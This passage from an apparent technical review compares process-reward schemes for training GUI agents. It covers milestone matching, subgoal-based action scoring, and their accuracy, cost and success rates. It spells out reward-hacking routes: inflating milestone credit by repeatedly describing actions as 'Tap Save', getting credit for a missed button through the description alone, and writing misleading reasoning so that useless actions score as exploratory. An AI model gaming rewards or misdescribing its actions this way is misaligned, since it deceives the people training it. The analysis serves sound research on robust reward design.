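An agent can also get credit for milestones it hasn't reached. Because GPT-4o replaces details with placeholders, entering the wrong date can match a milestone that contains "\<Date\>". The matching uses the description of the action rather than the resulting screen, so an agent that describes tapping Save but misses the button can still get credit. On 500 pairs of actions and milestones labelled by people, the matching was right 81.3 per cent of the time.

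The published pseudocode has another loophole because it never marks the last milestone complete. An agent can therefore reach that milestone repeatedly and raise $k$ above $K$. With four milestones and Zheng and colleagues' limit of 20 steps, an agent that fails the task could raise $k$ to 20 by describing every remaining action as "Tap Save". At the initial weight, its last step would earn up to 0.3 × (20/4 + 0.5) = 1.65, while a step in a successful attempt earns at most 1.3. The written description suggests that a milestone should count only once, so the training code may not have this flaw.

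Milestones can also miss real progress. If the list includes tapping a time slot, an agent that creates the event with a plus button may never match that milestone. The code doesn't credit later milestones until that one is matched, so the agent gets no credit for typing the title or saving. Revising the list could credit the new route, but the original route might then lose credit.

Useful checks are unlikely to become milestones because GPT-4o is told to keep only necessary steps. Suppose the milestones are the five actions in the shortest calendar route, and the group contains only that route and the detour. If every match has the same similarity, each milestone step gets an advantage of +0.71 and every other step gets −1.41, so the check is penalized as much as the stray swipe. Reducing the milestone weight makes no difference because both attempts succeed.

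### Judging each action by what follows

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, avoid a fixed list of milestones by dividing each attempt into the subgoals that the agent actually pursued. A 27-billion-parameter model does this from the instruction and the agent's written responses. The same model then labels each action in two ways: whether the agent carried it out correctly, and how it contributed to the subgoal. It can use later actions in the same subgoal as evidence. A correctly completed action gets one of these scores:

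| Contribution | Score |
|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 |
| Redundant | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 |

The model scores each subgoal on the same scale, then revises those scores after considering the whole attempt. An action's process reward is its own score multiplied by its subgoal's score, so a well-executed action earns little if the subgoal was pointless. Training keeps GRPO's outcome advantage and adds half of a process advantage, which compares the action's process reward with those of all the steps in the group.

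Of the three methods, only this one can recognize a useful check that finds no mistake. In the example of the two calendar routes, suppose every subgoal is scored 1.0, the five necessary actions 0.8 and the four useless ones 0.2. If the model labels the check useful and efficient, the process reward contributes +0.30 to the check's advantage. If the model labels it redundant, the reward contributes −0.71, so whether training encourages the check depends on that one label.

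Training can also reinforce a redundant action, because the action can still get a reward of up to 0.2. For example, if all the attempts in a group fail and the average process reward is 0.1, a redundant action with a reward of 0.2 gets a positive advantage. An agent could also try to make useless actions look exploratory, for instance by writing that it is opening the reminder settings to look for conflicts. The model is told, when it sets the task's requirements, that an agent's text doesn't prove an action correct, but it still uses that text.

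Shang and colleagues' scorer makes many mistakes. On a benchmark with human labels for every step, 30.6 per cent of the steps it flagged as errors were errors, and it found 57.2 per cent of all errors. SeekJudge's method, run on the same model, was right about 44.0 per cent of the steps it flagged but found 30.8 per cent of the errors. On another benchmark, which labels key good and bad actions, Shang and colleagues' scorer was right 81.3 per cent of the time.

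Their ablations on this second benchmark support the use of subgoals. Accuracy fell to 75.7 per cent with the whole attempt in one group, and to 73.7 per cent with fixed windows of five screenshots. When the action and subgoal scores were added instead of multiplied, the scorer rejected 53.5 per cent of bad actions, down from 73.9 per cent. These tests measure the scorer's accuracy, not the behaviour of agents trained with each version.

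Shang and colleagues trained an agent with the full method on OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two office programs. Averaged over three runs, its success rate was 34.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for outcome-only GRPO and 31.4 per cent with process rewards from SeekJudge. The gain was largest in Chrome, where the scores were 43.4, 37.0 and 38.3 per cent, in the same order. These results suggest that even an unreliable scorer can help. This may be because training still uses the outcome advantage and many of the scorer's errors average out, although errors that the agent learns to cause would not.

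### Cost and evidence compared with a length reward

A length reward takes almost no computation, since the training code only has to count steps. GiGPO takes little more. Feng and colleagues measured its additions at 0.54 seconds of an iteration lasting about 363 seconds, or 0.15 per cent (they report less than 0.002 per cent, apparently mistaking a fraction for a percentage). ADMIRE increased the time per training epoch by 12.7 per cent, while GPT-4o's step-by-step process reward increased it by 132.8 per cent.

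Shang and colleagues' method needs at least $3K+2$ calls to the 27-billion-parameter model for an attempt with $K$ subgoals, or 11 calls if the calendar task has three. Their system scores completed attempts while others are still running, which can reduce the delay somewhat but not the amount of computation.

The evidence that scoring steps raises success rates is at least as good as the evidence that length rewards do. ADMIRE and the method from Shang and colleagues each gained about 4 points over an outcome reward, while adding SPA to MobileRL with replay gained 2.0 points. But these figures are all uncertain and come from different models and tasks.

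There is more direct evidence that length rewards reduce redundant actions than that step scores do, because step counts are reported for SPA and LACL-GUI. The main comparisons for ClawGUI, ADMIRE and Shang and colleagues' method report success rates but not trajectory lengths. The planted-error test suggested earlier for length rewards could also compare SPA with step scores if it counted useless actions too.
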